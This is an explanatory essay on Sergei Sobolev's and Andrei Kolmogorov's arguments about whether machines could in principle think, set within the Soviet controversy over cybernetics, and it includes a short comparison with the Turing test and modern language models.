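# Sergei Sobolev's claim that machines could in principle think

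## Who was Sobolev, and why was machine thought a disputed subject in the USSR?

In the early 1960s the Soviet mathematician Sergei Sobolev publicly held that thinking is a process in matter and that a machine could in principle reproduce it. "In principle" means that no law of nature forbids a thinking machine, but leaves open when or whether anyone will build one. Ten years earlier, a Soviet scientist who said this in print would have been siding with cybernetics, which the press was then denouncing as an American pseudoscience. Sobolev had put his name to a defence of cybernetics well before the debate about thinking machines began.

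### A mathematician who had programmed a computer

Sobolev (1908–1989) came from St Petersburg, graduated from Leningrad University in 1929 and went to work at the Seismological Institute on the mathematics of waves. Wave equations relate rates of change in space and time, but physically sensible solutions often have kinks or jumps, where no ordinary rate of change exists. In the mid-1930s Sobolev defined the derivative indirectly, through the way a function averages out against smooth functions, so that a function with a kink could still count as a solution. Mathematicians call the resulting families of functions Sobolev spaces, and they are now essential to the study of differential equations. The Academy of Sciences made him its youngest full member in 1939.

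In 1943 he joined the secret laboratory that later became the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, where he served as deputy director. *Sergei Sobolev* (Prokhorov, 2020) describes his work there on uranium enrichment. A gaseous diffusion machine separates uranium isotopes only slightly, so a plant needs a long cascade of machines. Sobolev organised the computing department that calculated how the whole cascade would behave. At least three people did every calculation independently, because a mistake carried political as well as technical risks.

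An electronic machine would clearly help, and in early 1951 Sobolev began working with Isaak Bruk's team in Moscow, which was building a computer called the M-1. He backed an unusual proposal from a young mathematician, Yuli Shreider. Designers at the time thought each instruction should name three memory addresses, two for the inputs and one for the result. Shreider noticed that the result of one step is often an input to the next, so two addresses would be enough. The change let the machine address more memory and made matrix calculations possible. In early 1952 Sobolev used the M-1 for these calculations on the enrichment problem. Prokhorov, a sympathetic biographer, calls him practically the first professional programmer in the country. That is debatable, but hardly any other academician of his standing seems to have programmed a computer himself.

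Also in 1952, he took the chair of computational mathematics at Moscow University and brought in the mathematician Alexei Lyapunov to lecture on programming. In 1956, he and other scientists proposed a large research centre in Siberia. It became Akademgorodok, the "academic town" outside Novosibirsk, where Sobolev founded and first directed the Institute of Mathematics that now bears his name. Peters (2012) describes the town in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* as a refuge of privilege and relative intellectual freedom.

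### Cybernetics and the official philosophy

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, with a book of that name in 1948. He also extended some of its ideas to society. Its central idea is feedback, in which a regulator sends signals to the thing it controls, receives signals back about what that thing is actually doing, and uses them to form its next command. The loop works by information, and the energy that carries it can be tiny. Sobolev, Kitov and Ljapunov (1956), in *Základní rysy kybernetiky*, the Czech translation of a Russian article of 1955, give the example of a telephoned order that stops a factory. They draw the same loop for an automatic device and for a brain that moves a limb and receives signals back from the muscles. In the USSR the word "cybernetics" soon took on a wider meaning, and until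 about 1980 it was also a common name for what is now called computer science, including artificial intelligence.

Soviet scientists worked under an official philosophy, dialectical materialism, and two of its doctrines bore on machines. The first was that mind is a product of matter, so thought is the work of a brain and requires no soul. The second was that matter exists in higher and lower forms, and that the higher forms, such as life and society, have qualities and laws that cannot be reduced to those of the lower. Treating life or thought as only a mechanical or physical process was the error called "mechanicism". Pospelov and Fet (1998), in *Очерки истории информатики в России*, a collection of documents and memoirs on the history of Soviet computing, trace the early ban on Wiener's book to the second doctrine. Wiener thought that control in organisms, machines and economies followed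 common schemes, which conflicted with what Soviet citizens were being taught about the higher forms of matter.

A materialist could therefore argue either way about whether a machine could think. If thought is something that organised matter does, there seems to be no reason the matter must be living tissue. But if living and social matter has qualities that lower forms lack, a device of valves and wires may reproduce the outward results of thinking without thinking. Neither argument relied on a soul, and each side could accuse the other of misunderstanding materialism.

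Soviet critics' treatment of Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the eighteenth-century French author of *Man a Machine*, shows this awkwardness. In 1953, an author signing himself "Materialist" published the sharpest attack on cybernetics, accusing Wiener's followers of dragging science back two hundred years to La Mettrie. Yet he wrote that La Mettrie's comparison of man with a machine had been progressive in its day, because it was a weapon against belief in divine forces in the body. In the twentieth century, he thought, the same comparison served to belittle the worker and justify replacing him.

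### The campaign and the secret machines

The attacks began after *Time* put an American computer, the Harvard Mark III, on its cover in January 1950, drawn in military uniform, and asked whether man could build a superman. In May Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, ridiculed Wiener and the American enthusiasm for "thinking machines". The historian Slava Gerovitch, writing in *Nautilus*, concludes that Agapov had not read Wiener's book and took what he knew from *Time*. Libraries then withdrew the book, and the next critic, the psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky, drew largely on Agapov. Other critics followed. They accused cybernetics of two opposite errors, calling it mechanistic because it reduced the brain to signalling and idealist because Wiener had remarked that information is neither matter nor energy.

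"Materialist" made the most careful case against cybernetics, in the journal *Voprosy filosofii* ("Problems of Philosophy"), under the title "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?". He praised computers for their speed and accuracy, and noted that Soviet builders and planners needed them too, but he objected to treating the computer as a model of the brain. A London professor, John Young, had called the brain a giant calculating machine with fifteen billion cells, compared with 23,000 valves in the largest existing machine. "Materialist" thought this turned a difference of quality into one of quantity. He countered with the physiology of Ivan Pavlov, the Russian discoverer of the conditioned reflex, according to which human speech adds a new principle to the workings of the nervous system. Much of the rest of the article is abuse. In 1954 the *Concise Philosophical Dictionary*, printed in a million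 and a half copies, defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" and "a form of contemporary mechanicism".

It is debatable how far this amounted to persecution. Peters finds no direct evidence that Stalin was involved and regards the campaign as fairly routine anti-Americanism, milder than what geneticists endured. Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР*, goes further and thinks that Soviet philosophers have little to apologise for. He argues that nobody could have ordered a nationwide campaign after Stalin died in March 1953. He also repeats a story that the dictionary entry came from the deputy of Sergei Lebedev, the country's leading computer designer, rather than from a philosopher. The story rests on an unnamed informant, and he offers it only as a possibility. His argument about 1953 is stronger, but the attacks had been running for three years by then, and Wiener's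 book was in fact withdrawn.

Meanwhile, the state was building computers. Lebedev's MESM began operating in Kiev in 1951, and his larger BESM followed in Moscow. A rival ministry produced the Strela. Seven Strelas went to military users and helped with work that included the design of the hydrogen bomb. The people who ran these computers had to choose their words carefully. According to Nautilus, they wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information", and even "logical operations" was risky because it might imply that machines could think.

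### How the article of 1955 came about

Military secrecy also kept Wiener's book available to the people who could use it. In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, a young engineer officer whose job was to look for military uses of computers, found a copy in the secret library of a Moscow design bureau. He decided that cybernetics was a serious science and took the matter to Lyapunov, who had taught at his military academy. Lyapunov encouraged him to write an article and promised to sign it with him. Kitov wrote the draft, and the two men then sought a more powerful co-author. They visited Sobolev at his dacha in Zvenigorod, west of Moscow, where he discussed the text with them and agreed to be the third author.

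Peters, who tells this story, adds that nobody knows how much of the 1955 article Sobolev wrote. Its wording is therefore weak evidence of his private opinions. Much of his usefulness came from being the senior signatory and having worked on the atomic project. But he also defended cybernetics in public several times in the late 1950s, and he and Lyapunov signed another paper (Sobolew and Ljapunov 1959), published in Czech in *Kybernetika a přírodověda* ("Cybernetics and Natural Science").

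Kitov and Lyapunov offered the piece to *Voprosy filosofii*, the journal that had published "Materialist". Peters dates this first approach to 1952 and Prokhorov to 1953. The later date fits better if the article was a reply to "Materialist", as Prokhorov says it was, and Pospelov and Fet agree. The editors did not object, but they wanted permission from the Party's Central Committee. Officials there agreed that the attitude to cybernetics had to change and advised the two men to win over the scientists first. So Kitov and Lyapunov lectured at institutes. A footnote to the article lists some of the places, including the Energy Institute, the Steklov Mathematical Institute and the biology faculty of Moscow University. Pospelov remembered a 1954 seminar where philosophers and biologists argued so fiercely that the meeting had to break off twice for long intervals while people settled some of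 the objections in private.

The editorial board accepted the article, according to a transcript marked 26 May 1955 that Pospelov and Fet print. Mark Rozental, who presided, had co-edited the dictionary with the "pseudoscience" entry a year before. Kitov and Lyapunov spoke for the authors; Sobolev does not appear among the speakers. The board was friendly but uneasy about the comparison of brains with machines, and it asked for changes. The draft attributed the difference between human thought and a computer's work ultimately to the enormous difference in the number of elements, which board members called wrong. The draft also said that computers could model only certain narrow processes of thought "at the present stage" of their development. One editor wanted that phrase removed in case readers took it as a hint that machines might one day replace man entirely. Neither phrase is in the printed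 text, so some of its firmness about the gulf between mind and machine came from the editors.

Lyapunov thought such firmness was dangerous. He did not believe that a machine could take over all of human consciousness, but he did not want the authors to declare that it could never perform creative acts. If a machine then performed one, he told the board, people would say that their ideology and their forecasts were worthless.

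"The Main Features of Cybernetics" appeared in the journal's fourth issue of 1955, under the names of Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov. The same issue carried a second defence, "What Is Cybernetics?", which Sobolev had also read and commented on. It was by Ernst Kolman, a philosopher with a long record of denouncing scientists on behalf of the Party. Readers knew that the journal had official approval, so they understood that cybernetics was now acceptable. When the publisher printed more copies of the *Concise Philosophical Dictionary* that year, the entry on cybernetics was missing. In *Role of Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov in Development of Electronic Computers*, Marchuk calls "The Main Features of Cybernetics" the first Soviet article on the subject and credits it with starting a nationwide discussion. But Marchuk was a friend of the authors, and his account leaves out the years of lectures and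 the change in political climate after Stalin's death, without which no editor would have dared to print the article.

### From toleration to Party policy

Cybernetics then gained recognition quickly. A Russian translation of Wiener's book, with cuts, was on sale in 1958. That year the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* also carried a respectful entry on cybernetics by Andrei Kolmogorov, the most eminent Soviet mathematician of the time. Aksel Berg, an admiral and engineer who had been deputy minister of defence for radio-electronics, became an organiser of the new science. On 10 April 1959 he reported to the Presidium of the Academy of Sciences, which voted unanimously to set up a Council on Cybernetics with him as chairman.

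The Council had no paid staff for its first two years and only three posts in 1961. Berg had wanted a full research institute, but his advisers could not agree on what cybernetics was. Mathematicians among them feared that a loose definition would let in people without mathematical training, while others saw cybernetics as a method for every science. Still, the Council gave the subject a place in the Academy, and in 1961 it launched a series of volumes called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. At that year's Party Congress, the leadership named cybernetics as one of the chief tools for building a communist society.

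None of this settled whether a machine could think. In the paper arguing their case to the Academy, Berg and his colleagues called for a Soviet school of cybernetics that would avoid two mistakes: the failure at home to understand what cybernetics could do, and the tendency of "bourgeois science" towards what they called the "animation of the machine" and the belittling of man. A Soviet scientist in 1961 could thus build computers, teach programming and cite Wiener with the Party's approval, but still had to be careful about crediting a machine with life or thought. Kolmogorov set that caution aside in his lecture that year, "Automata and Life".

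## What did Kolmogorov argue in 1961?

In his lecture "Automata and Life", Kolmogorov argued that people could in principle create artificial beings that live and think. He counted himself among the most reckless cyberneticists, who believed that cybernetics could analyse life in full, including human consciousness. He had previously been more guarded. In his 1958 encyclopedia article, which Pospelov and Fet reprint, he wrote that machines could take over any mental work that people could strictly delimit and formally describe, but that they performed only auxiliary operations towards goals that people had set. A year later, in his introduction to a Russian translation of a textbook by the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby, he called the purposeful work of machines a technical appendage to human purposes.

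### From a seminar to a youth magazine

Kolmogorov prepared the talk as a seminar for researchers and graduate students in the mechanics and mathematics faculty of Moscow University. The university made copies of his theses, which a list of his writings on math.ru dates to 1 March 1961. By the time he spoke, on 6 April, the seminar had become a public lecture. N. G. Rychkova, who worked in his laboratory, then wrote a popular account, which the magazine *Tekhnika–molodezhi* ("Technology for Youth") printed in October and November. *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis, 1968) later reprinted her account.

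Kolmogorov wrote a preface to the account, dated 25 August, with five numbered theses. He confirmed that Rychkova had the essentials right, but warned that the wording, and so some shades of meaning, was sometimes hers. The theses are therefore the best evidence of his views, though nearly all the examples come from the longer account.

The article caused alarm before it came out. Berg, who chaired the Academy's Council on Cybernetics, sent Kolmogorov an inquiry, whose text is unknown. In his reply, which Pospelov and Fet published, Kolmogorov set out the five theses and said he feared that they would provoke great disputes. He wrote that people were uneasy about what he had actually said, not about any defects in Rychkova's account. He promised to defend the theses in a weightier publication, but said that this would take time and that he saw nothing terrible in a popular version appearing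 first. But he had agreed with the editors that they would listen to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, if Keldysh found this quite impermissible. Kolmogorov added that he could not understand what the reasons for such an objection might be, since the ideas were not new and many Soviet colleagues shared them.

Keldysh evidently did not stop the article, and in 1962 Kolmogorov published "Artificial Intelligent Beings Are Possible" in the weekly *Nedelya*. As he had expected, disputes followed. The literary critic Boris Bialik attacked the lecture, Sobolev answered him, and in June 1962 participants at a large Moscow conference argued over whether machines could think.

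### The five theses

Kolmogorov began with Friedrich Engels, the co-founder of Marxism, who had defined life as a special form of existence of protein bodies. He called this definition progressive and correct for as long as people dealt only with life on Earth. But he argued that science needed a more general definition, because space travellers might meet beings that had all the important properties of living and even thinking creatures but a quite different structure. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth six days after the lecture. The argument also let Kolmogorov set Engels's definition aside without calling it a mistake. In the lecture he made fun of the novelist Ivan Yefremov, who held that all perfect things resemble each other, so that any advanced being ought to have two eyes and a nose. Kolmogorov asked why a highly organised being should not look like a thin film of mould spread over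 rocks.

His second thesis was that electronic technology could model life and thought, even though computers are discrete. A discrete device works in steps. Each of its elements has a few possible states, and an element's next state depends on the present states of a fairly small number of others. Kolmogorov thought that a slalom racer's brain most likely uses a discrete mechanism to work out even the smooth curve of the descent. When others pointed to the role of chance in the brain, he answered that automata could imitate chance too. Their designers would need to take care, because a prepared list of random numbers stops being random when a machine uses it too often. He thought that living things combine discrete and continuous processes, but he knew of no sound argument that purely discrete mechanisms could do less.

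The size of the brain was a harder problem, since the cortex alone has roughly ten billion nerve cells. Kolmogorov pointed out that conscious thought handles little information. A slalom racer takes in and processes more in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of hard thinking. He concluded that a model of conscious life might need far fewer elements than a model of the whole brain. This conclusion is doubtful, because conscious thought may depend on all of the brain's unconscious processing.

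He had a better argument about what large numbers of simple parts can do. He called a number small if one can list every possible circuit with that many elements, medium if one can list the elements but not all the circuits, and large if one can only invent a notation for the elements. Three switches, for instance, have 2³ = 8 combinations of positions. A lamp may be on or off for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 different ways for the switches to control it. With five switches there are 2³² = 4,294,967,296 ways, and nobody could write them all out. For a person, then, three is a small number and five no longer is. Kolmogorov put the sizes roughly as follows:

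| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Machine | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10 to the power 10¹⁰ |

A finite system can have more possible behaviours than anyone could survey, so there is no need to credit living things with infinite complexity. Kolmogorov argued that a system of very many elements, each doing only arithmetic, can acquire qualitatively new properties. This was his answer to the charge of mechanicism. He could agree that thought has qualities that no single valve or nerve cell has, and still expect those qualities from a machine with enough parts. A youth magazine printed this argument in 1961, six years after the editors of *Voprosy filosofii* had kept a milder version out of the 1955 article.

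In his third thesis, the famous one, Kolmogorov argued that if we define "living" or "able to think" purely by what a system does, we have to admit that creating living and thinking beings artificially is fully possible in principle. He gave an example of such a definition, under which any material system with which one can sensibly discuss problems of modern science or literature would count as thinking.

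He then warned his own side against exaggeration. He said the real successes of cybernetics were much more modest than popular books and articles suggested, and that descriptions of machines that "composed" music or wrote verse often rested on an extremely crude idea of human creativity. In the lecture he explained how one composing machine worked. Its memory held many tunes, say seventy cowboy songs. The machine took four notes of one song, found other places where the same four notes occurred in that order, picked one at random and copied the note that came next. Then it repeated the search with the latest four notes. If it had to match seven notes, it would replay one song to the end, because two songs hardly ever share seven notes in a row. If it matched only two, it had so many continuations to choose from that the result was cacophony. Yet some writers seriously claimed that a longer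 match would give classical music and a shorter one modern jazz. Kolmogorov objected that such a machine modelled only the outward side of composing, and that nobody could yet say in objective terms how a being that needs music differs from one that does not.

Kolmogorov was equally critical of colleagues who ignored other sciences. At the Moscow House of Writers, he had heard a speaker declare that medicine now belonged to specialists in automatic control because differential equations describe the body's cyclic processes. He said cyberneticists had so far studied conditioned reflexes, the simplest mental acts, and formal logic, one of the most complex, but had hardly studied the wide range of mental activity in between.

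Kolmogorov regretted sending this warning, the fourth point in his letter, to Berg. He forwarded a copy of the letter to Lyapunov with a note, in which he wondered whether it had been sensible to include that point in a reply to Berg. He explained that he had really written it for cyberneticists' internal discussions. Perhaps he feared that admitting to inflated claims would be awkward for Berg, whose job was to promote cybernetics. In the note, he expressed no such doubts about artificial living beings.

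The fifth thesis was that progress in understanding the brain, and even the highest forms of creativity, cannot diminish the value and beauty of what people create. Kolmogorov supposed that this was what the magazine's editors meant by their subheading "Materialism is wonderful!" He thought that hostility to cybernetics came from a reluctance to admit that man is a material system of finite complexity and limited perfection, which other systems can therefore imitate. Some people recoiled from the idea of encoding a person and sending him by telegraph, and Kolmogorov attributed such feelings to half-knowledge. He found it very satisfying that human beings, who not long ago had thought simple arithmetic lofty and incomprehensible, could make such complicated things. The thesis doesn't prove that a thinking machine is possible, but it responds to the objection that the idea is degrading.

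### What the argument rests on

Kolmogorov did not set out his case as a formal proof, but its steps are fairly clear:

1. A human being is a material system of finite complexity.
2. People can in principle reproduce the organisation of such a system in other materials, including discrete electronic elements.
3. Whether a system lives or thinks depends on what it does and not on what it is made of.
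4. People can therefore in principle build a system that lives and thinks.

Some opponents used the mathematical theory of algorithms to attack the comparison of man and machine. Mathematicians had proved that any sufficiently rich formal system contains meaningful questions that the system cannot settle. These critics said that a machine could work through the system, but only human thought could find the right answer to such a question. Kolmogorov replied that they were comparing the machine with an imaginary man who can answer every question and carry out calculations of any length. By that standard, people do not think either. To reach it, he joked, humanity would have to settle among the stars, calculate throughout infinite space and hand the work down to its descendants. The Czech philosopher Ladislav Tondl (1963), in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky*, called Kolmogorov an extreme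 optimist but agreed with him here. He wrote that no machine will solve a problem that has no algorithmic solution, and that no human being will solve it by algorithm either.

The argument depends mostly on the functional definition. Someone can accept that man is a finite material system, and that engineers might one day copy everything he does, and still deny that the copy would think. A computer model of an adding machine really does add, but a computer model of a flood makes nothing wet. Kolmogorov's conclusion follows if thinking is like addition in this respect, and by using the functional definition he assumes that it is. His critics could have accused him of settling the question by definition, which he himself complained that others did. For example, he objected to defining a machine as something that people make, because this ruled out machines that reproduce themselves.

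Kolmogorov had reasons for judging by function. We have no access to any inner life but our own, yet we can see quite clearly what a cat or a dog wants by watching it attentively, and with more trouble we might do the same with birds and fish. If we deny that science can ever define "will", "thought" and "emotion" objectively, he argued, we have no defence against solipsism, the view that one's own mind is the only one. He admitted that judging from behaviour could be difficult. He imagined an observer with no sympathy for human beings watching a crowd gather one evening. A few people climb on to a platform and make disorderly movements, the rest sit quietly, and then everyone goes home. He asked whether the observer could tell a night at the theatre from a fault in the mechanism.

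All this makes a good case that behaviour is our best evidence of thought in others, but not that thought consists in behaviour. Tondl objected to tests of this kind in general because we cannot infer "the machine thinks" from "X is convinced that the machine thinks". He also reported Wiener's more relaxed view that whether we call a machine's imitation of a living thing "life" is a matter of linguistic convention.

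Kolmogorov thought that materialism firmly supported his view. In his strongest statement of this, translated in a 1964 CIA report on Soviet research into artificial intelligence, he argued that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being can justly be called a thinking being, and that a materialist has no well-grounded argument in principle against this. He called this view the contemporary form of the belief that life arose naturally and that consciousness has a material basis.

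But materialism was also compatible with the opposite view. Berg wrote in 1962 that only living nerve cells, combined in a human brain, could think. Kolmogorov's remark about large numbers of simple elements weakens this objection because it shows how new qualities might arise in a machine, though it cannot show that thought would be one of them. Still, Kolmogorov claimed only that such a machine was possible in principle, and Berg named no law of nature that would rule it out.

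### A system one can talk to

Kolmogorov's example of a thinking system resembles a proposal that the British mathematician Alan Turing made in 1950. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in written conversation. Kolmogorov thought this elegant but slightly beside the point, because he wanted to know whether people could create new life as highly organised as their own and perhaps completely unlike it. By his criterion, the mould on the rocks would count as thinking if it could follow an argument about physics, answer objections and say something sensible about a novel, even though nobody would mistake it for a human being. He also wanted to know whether machines could be glad or sad, or want something, which this criterion does not test.

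Today's language models meet the criterion as he worded it, since people discuss science and literature with them every day. They also do well at Turing's game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had each judge exchange messages for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, then decide which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers instructed it to play a particular human character, but only 36 per cent of the time without the character, so the game partly measures acting, which Kolmogorov did not ask for. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, still fooled judges 23 per cent of the time, which supports Tondl's warning about convinced observers. None of this settles whether a language model is conscious. Kolmogorov inferred inner states from behaviour, which is reasonable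 with a dog, because a dog has not learned its whimpering from descriptions of pain. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it could speak fluently of joy or boredom whether or not it felt either.

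## What did Sobolev claim, and whom was he answering?

Sobolev was answering Boris Bialik, a literary critic who had attacked Kolmogorov's lecture. Sobolev reportedly replied that thinking is a process in matter and that a machine could in principle reproduce it. The evidence is second-hand and includes only his conclusion, not his wording or Bialik's specific objections. Bialik's piece was probably called "Comrades, Are You Serious?" and the reply "Yes, This Is Quite Serious!". Both probably appeared in Berg and Kol'man's *The possible and the impossible in cybernetics* (1963), but neither the titles nor the volume is confirmed.

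Sobolev's likely reasons must be inferred from his other writings. He signed two articles on cybernetics in *Voprosy filosofii*, in 1955 and 1958, and wrote about the future of computers for newspapers in 1961 and 1968. The 1958 paper and the newspaper articles do not state the claim explicitly, but they show that in print he was reluctant to set any limit on what machines might do, and almost as reluctant to promise a machine that thinks.

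### A line and its segments

The 1955 article is the weaker of the two pieces of evidence. Kitov drafted it, and Flores calls him its primary author in *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022). The editors also objected to its two boldest ideas, which concerned the brain's greater number of elements and the limits of computers "at the present stage".

Three years later, in the same journal, Sobolev and Lyapunov put both ideas more carefully in "Cybernetics and Natural Science". They wrote that it was probably still impossible to decide whether brain and machine differ in principle or whether the brain is merely more powerful. People were better "today" at adapting, forming new concepts and discovering unexpected regularities. Machines were already faster, and better at storing what a task required, completely forgetting what it did not, and searching through many logical possibilities.

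The two mathematicians remarked that they were not philosophers, but they considered the difference between a brain and a computer mainly a problem for cybernetics, and said that solving it would take more data. They denied equating consciousness with the work of a machine, but they did not accept that anyone could yet draw a sharp boundary around a "specifically human" kind of mental work that machines could never do.

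They used a comparison from geometry to explain how both denials could be true. On a straight line with a marked starting point, for any other point you choose, you can mark off a segment from the start that includes it, but no segment includes the whole line. In the same way, they suggested, any particular act of consciousness can be handed over to a machine, but one could hardly build a machine that took over all the functions of human consciousness.

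The comparison depends on the order of two phrases. "For every act there is a machine that can perform it" does not imply "there is a machine that can perform every act", just as "every number has a larger number" does not imply that some number is larger than all the others. Lyapunov had told the editorial board in 1955 that he did not believe a machine could take over all of human consciousness. With the comparison, he could keep that belief without naming anything machines could not do.

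The comparison rules out less than it seems to. It works only if a mind's possible acts extend without end, as a line does. One person performs a finite number of acts in a lifetime, and any finite set of points on a line fits within a long enough segment. Someone might reply that a mind also includes all the things it could have done. Tondl had an answer to this, although he was discussing other writers. He accepted that no finite description exhausts the brain, but pointed out that this is true of any material system, and argued that the brain's possible responses to given situations are finite in number. If he is right, the comparison allows for a machine that matches any particular human being, and at most excludes one that could do everything human thought might ever come to do.

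A segment also has a fixed length, whereas a computer can take on new work. The same paper contrasts James Watt's governor, which can only keep a steam engine running evenly, with a universal computer, which can switch from calculating the profile of a wing to playing dominoes when someone loads another program. Memory and time limit such a machine, but its list of programs is not fixed in advance. Sobolev and Lyapunov did not discuss how this affects their comparison.

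### How to hand a mental act to a machine

Sobolev and Lyapunov's belief that any single act could be transferred to a machine came from a practical method. To automate steel welding, they said, engineers must first reconstruct how experienced welders think by studying how the welders react to signs in the process. The engineers then break this thinking down into elementary operations and the logical conditions under which each one follows another. The result is an algorithm, a procedure definite enough for a machine to carry out.

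Often nobody can write down exactly what an expert does. The paper's example was translation, where early programs relied on a dictionary and on rules matching sentence structures in one language to those in another. Such a program will not reproduce a particular translator's work, but two good translators do not produce the same text either. Sobolev and Lyapunov therefore proposed that engineers repeatedly compare the algorithm's results with those of an experienced person or team, improve it while its average quality is lower, and put it to use once it has caught up. This is a sensible way to judge a translation, but it does not show whether the program understood the text, and the two men did not say that it did.

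They also answered the common objection that a machine can do only what its designer has thought of. Ashby's homeostat, a device that seeks a stable state, starts with one arrangement of its controls and switches to another at random if it cannot become stable. In most cases it eventually succeeds, and the arrangement it reaches may be one that the designer neither planned nor knew about. A second example came from American steelmaking. A computer with an incomplete program observed a blast furnace and its skilled crew, worked out the missing values from what the crew did, and after some months ran the furnace itself. Sobolev and Lyapunov thought it conceivable that a machine that had learned from several crews would find better methods than one that had learned from a single crew.

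Another difficulty came from problems that no algorithm can solve in general, which Kolmogorov also took up later. The first examples, from the 1930s, looked artificial, but the Soviet mathematician Pyotr Novikov found one in ordinary algebra. In group theory, many different strings of symbols can stand for the same element, and Novikov proved that no algorithm can always tell whether two strings do. A person may still solve particular cases, which could look like a power that machines lack. The two authors replied that a powerful machine might also find solvable cases by trial.

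The paper describes patients who can speak and write correctly and understand speech, but can no longer understand written text. Others understand both speech and writing, and can express themselves in writing but not aloud. People who know several languages sometimes lose just one of them, even their mother tongue. Sobolev and Lyapunov concluded that language uses several distinct flows of information, which take different routes through the brain, so illness can damage one and spare another. If parts of a mental ability can be lost separately, scientists can study and model them separately. That makes it more plausible that mental acts could be transferred to machines piece by piece, though a separable part of language is still far from a whole mind.

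### What Sobolev told newspaper readers

The *Literary Gazette* published Sobolev's article "The Poetry of Mathematics" on 14 December 1961, a few weeks after *Tekhnika–molodezhi* finished printing Kolmogorov's lecture. He asked readers to imagine a newspaper of 1981, in which he expected mathematics to have replaced some of the football coverage. Most of the article describes work in Novosibirsk. For instance, his colleagues used a computer to analyse curves of heart activity, and it was sometimes more "sensitive" than an experienced doctor because it detected irregularities that the eye missed.

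Then he turned to creativity. Electronic verses and melodies already existed, he wrote, but it was hard to take them seriously, let alone to speak of machines as rivals to poets and composers. He quoted Kolmogorov's warning that descriptions of machine composers sometimes rest on a crude idea of human creative work. Sobolev concluded that lyric poets had nothing to fear, but that machines would probably soon be able to do auxiliary jobs such as orchestrating a piece of music or arranging an opera for piano. In another article for the same paper, in June 1962, he admitted that he had tried both music and poetry himself when young, and that without his schoolteachers he might have become a mediocre musician or a failed poet.

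Sobolev's piece in the *Literary Gazette* that December would have been fairly reassuring to a literary critic. He left out Kolmogorov's thesis that people could in principle create living and thinking beings, and repeated only the accompanying caution. He did not necessarily reject the thesis, since he was writing about the uses of mathematics and his remarks about poets concerned the machines of his own day. But the omission is a reason not to assume that he endorsed everything in the lecture.

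He also dismissed the "gloomy prophecies" of certain foreign science-fiction writers about thinking mechanisms that would crush and destroy mankind. He wrote that cybernetics would walk beside people as a friend, and that machines would take over more and more of the rough work, freeing human minds for creation. He offered no argument that a machine able to think would be content with the rough work. He did not discuss whether a machine could feel, either in this article or in the paper with Lyapunov.

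He came closest to the in-principle claim in "All-Powerful Mathematics", which the Party newspaper *Pravda* published on 2 June 1968. By then his examples included a program for gold prospecting. Geologists used seventy signs to judge whether a site was promising, and these formed far too many combinations for anyone to check one by one. The program weighed the signs by their influence and built a simplified formula that indicated where to look. Sobolev still thought a machine could compete with only one human ability at a time, such as fast calculation.

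Sobolev wrote that nobody could yet foresee when machines comparable to the human brain would be built. Computers would first have to become far better than any then operating or being designed, and scientists were far from knowing everything the brain could do. New machines might have to use chemical reactions instead of semiconductors. But he had no doubt that better machines would come, and he expected them to pose astonishing problems as well as solve them.

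Sobolev was unsure when such machines would be built, but he gave no hint that anything ruled them out. His remark about posing problems went further than Kolmogorov had ten years earlier, when he still left the choice of goals to people. Sobolev did not say that a machine would have purposes of its own, but he allowed that it might choose which questions to ask, which is a large part of a mathematician's work.

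### From matter to machine

The claim credited to Sobolev starts from two premises: thinking is a process in matter, and such processes obey laws. It also needs something like a third premise, that whatever obeys laws can be reproduced in another material system. A Soviet philosopher would have accepted the first two, perhaps adding that higher forms of matter have laws of their own. The third is doubtful, and it does not follow from materialism. An iron bar's magnetism obeys laws, but no arrangement of wooden blocks will reproduce it. Some processes depend on what a thing is made of, and extending the claim from brains to computers requires a reason to believe that thinking is not one of them.

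Sobolev and Lyapunov gave a partial argument. They wrote that cyberneticists sometimes set aside a system's physical nature and study the flows of information through it, the algorithms that process the information, and the general structure that makes this possible. In such a description, nerve impulses and electrical pulses can play the same role. But a feature that scientists leave out of a description may still matter to the system they describe. The practical success of cybernetics does not settle the question either, although Sobolev and Lyapunov thought it showed that the field had no faulty philosophy in its foundations. A computer that runs a blast furnace proves that the task does not require nerve cells, but it does not show whether consciousness requires them.

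Tondl illustrated the difficulty with an artificial kidney. When doctors say that it has the same properties as a natural one, they mean that it can stand in for the natural kidney during an operation with the least possible risk, not that it has the same shape or construction. Everyone knows which function matters in a kidney, but people disagree about which functions matter in thinking, and Tondl considered it much harder to say what people do when they think than what a computer does. The third step is therefore fairly safe for any function that one can specify, such as translating a page or diagnosing a weak heart, but for thought as a whole it assumes that a list of such functions would be complete.

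Materialism does give good support to a more modest claim. If a brain thinks because of what its matter is and how that matter is organised, then an artificial brain with the same kinds of matter and the same organisation should think too, since materialism holds that thinking requires no soul. This makes Sobolev's remark about chemical reactions interesting, though he was discussing computing power, not consciousness. Tondl had already mentioned early work on chemical and biochemical computers, and observed that machines might come to resemble their natural models in material as well as function. An opponent who insisted on living tissue could then accept an artificial thinker and argue only about whether to call it a machine.

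Kolmogorov made a stronger claim than Sobolev. He held that discrete electronic devices would be enough for thinking, and he supported this by defining thinking by its function. In these writings, Sobolev did not define thinking or commit himself to electronics. His vaguer view is harder to refute, but it also gives doubters less reason to change their minds.

It is also unclear how much of a person's thinking Sobolev claimed a machine could reproduce. He may have argued against Bialik only that a machine could reproduce any given act of thinking, which he had already claimed in his 1958 paper with Lyapunov. If he meant the whole of a person's thinking, he had gone beyond that paper and agreed with Kolmogorov.

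## What did the other critics object, and how were they answered?

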